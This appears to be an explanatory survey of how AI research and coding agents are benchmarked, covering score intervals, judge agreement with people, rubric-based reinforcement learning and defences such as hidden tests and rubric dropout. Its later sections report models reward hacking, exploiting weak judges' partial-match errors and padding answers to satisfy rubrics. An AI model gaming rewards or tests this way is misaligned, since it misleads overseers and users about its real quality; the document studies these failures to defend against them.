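To compare two systems, an evaluator should resample the differences between their scores on each task. Cole and colleagues give an example in OWE-Bench, their set of 26 engineering tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6 percent, with an interval of 46.2 to 63.0, and GPT-6 Astra scored 44.2 percent, with an interval of 36.5 to 51.9. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, computed task by task, is 3.7 to 17.1 points, which is clearly above zero. Hard tasks lower both systems' scores, and taking the difference on each task removes that shared variation.

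Rerunning an unchanged system shows how much its scores vary by chance. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) did this three days apart on a set of simulated retail tasks. The average did not change, but the interval for the change ran from −6.98 to +7.27 points, so the paper treats differences of a few points on those tasks as noise.

These intervals account for random variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not for a judge that is consistently too strict with one system, because the same strict verdicts appear in every resample.

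### Why agreement with people does not settle the matter

Benchmark designers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people, but the level of agreement depends on what the judge has to decide. When Yao and colleagues compared their judge with a human on 300 outputs, the two agreed on 98.4 percent of verdicts about whether a claim had support and 76.0 percent of those about quality.

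How far a judge's scores can be trusted also depends on who wrote the text. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of situation reports on humanitarian emergencies, used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For one judge, kappa was 0.762 on reports by professionals and 0.470 on machine-written ones. Each figure rests on only 50 items, but a benchmark of AI reports needs agreement measured on machine-written text.

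Human experts are also an imperfect standard for checking scores. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan and colleagues found that two financial analysts agreed on 81.1 percent of verdicts on average, while a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8 percent. A model can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, but this doesn't show that the shared verdicts are right. In the DeepFact study, specialists correctly judged only 60.8 percent of hidden test claims in their own fields, so a benchmark that used their labels would have penalized a more accurate judge.

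People and models can also miss the same thing, so their scores can agree and still be wrong. For example, neither may have heard of a new law that the Lisbon report overlooks.

Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote criteria to make them clearer, without using human labels. The model judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. A criterion can be clear and still specify the wrong requirement. Judges also tend to reward polish, length and confident detail.

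### How well models rank whole reports

The same doubts apply when a model compares complete reports. In DeepResearch RewardBench, Liu and colleagues had 19 models compare 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four reports. This table shows some of the strongest models.

| Model | Better of two | Best of three | Order of three | Best of four | Order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
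| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25% | 4.2% |

Models are better at finding the best report than at putting all of them in order, which is fairly encouraging for a benchmark that only has to name a winner. The ranking of the models is less certain. The standard error of the 60.6 percent figure is about 8.5 points because there are only 33 groups of four. GPT-4.1's lead on pairs also calls for some caution because the researchers had used that model in an early stage of scoring part of the data.

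When the models scored each report separately instead of comparing reports side by side, their accuracy dropped by 24.8 points on pairs and 28.4 points on groups of four. They gave many reports an 80 or 85, which produced ties. But in side-by-side comparisons, changing the order of the reports moved accuracy by up to 7 points.

To check the correct rankings, three annotators ranked the reports separately and at first agreed 63 percent of the time. Discussion raised this to about 85 percent, and the researchers discarded cases without a consensus. The models are probably less accurate on a random pair of reports than on the remaining cases, because those are the ones on which careful readers can agree.

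Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts and attributed 63.5 percent of them to judges that weighted criteria differently from the rubric. In one case, the rubric gave most weight to explaining why small models learn better from a larger model's outputs than from trial and reward, but all three judges preferred a report with newer sources and concrete test results. The study counts this as an error, though a reader who wanted current evidence might agree with the judges.

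Other verdicts were plainly wrong. Two judges dismissed a Chinese film's box-office record as a fabrication. They did not know about the recent film and mistook a Chinese unit of 100 million for a billion.

### Rubrics as training rewards

Rubric scores can also be used to train a system. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained an open model with eight billion parameters to write research reports. The model first imitated research sessions generated by GPT-5, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 9,000 requests for long answers, with a reward that came mainly from a rubric. The rubric score uses the same formula as ResearchRubrics, with half credit for partly met criteria.

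For most requests, a second model searches the web and writes a starting set of criteria, which stays in place throughout training. At each training step, the second model reads several answers to the same request from the model being trained and writes new criteria. Some reward useful information in one of the answers, and others penalize tricks such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look accurate. The program deletes any new criterion on which all answers score the same and keeps those on which their scores differ most.

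Average scores on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 after the imitation stage to 65.6 after reinforcement learning, compared with 64.9 for OpenAI's deep research system. Updating the criteria during training added up to 2 points over using the starting set alone. All four benchmarks use rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning what rubrics usually reward. But accuracy on short factual questions rose from 58.0 to 61.3 percent, even though reinforcement learning used only long answers. That suggests the model also became better at finding information.

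A system may learn to satisfy the rubric without doing the task better. Shao and colleagues found that the training run with the highest reward did not always produce the model with the best benchmark scores. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had three leading models check the criteria that the trained models had newly learned to satisfy.

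| Training judge | Newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected, medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

The judge wrongly credited familiar kinds of partial matches, in which an answer covered one half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required claim. Training had led to answers that exploited these errors.

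Using a better judge solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they followed the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria were about whether something was present, so the easiest way to earn points was to add more. A hotel report from a model trained this way would probably cover permits, demand, competitors and staffing, but might get more of the figures wrong.

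### Private tests, hidden scripts and changing criteria

The simplest defence is to test on tasks that developers cannot train on. In a study of engineering tasks by Cole and colleagues, agents could test their work on some cases but not on others, and they scored 18 points lower on average on the hidden cases. The study doesn't cover search, but it shows how inflated a score can be when a system's developer, or the system itself, can see the test.

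An evaluator who tests a commercial search product has to send the tasks to the company that runs it, so only the grading criteria can stay secret. Hiding the judge's scripts protects those criteria but prevents outsiders from finding faults in the scripts. Mind2Web 2 published its scripts, which exposed its criteria but made it possible for outsiders to find faults, such as a script that could reward an answer for repeating one author's name five times.

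Criteria that change are harder for a model to exploit. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use a method that needs less computation. It leaves the criteria as written and ignores a random selection of them, usually 30 or 50 percent, at each training step. With ordinary training, the training judge's score on difficult medical questions rose to 72 percent, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were left out, compared with 21.5 points in ordinary training.

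Rubrics often contain redundant criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria require clear organization in different words and each has a 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that groups similar criteria and removes each group as a block, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

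Benchmark designers could borrow the idea by writing more criteria than they need and drawing a new selection for each edition. They would need to score every system in a comparison on the same selection, as Yang and colleagues do for all answers to one prompt. Otherwise a system could lead only because its criteria were easier.
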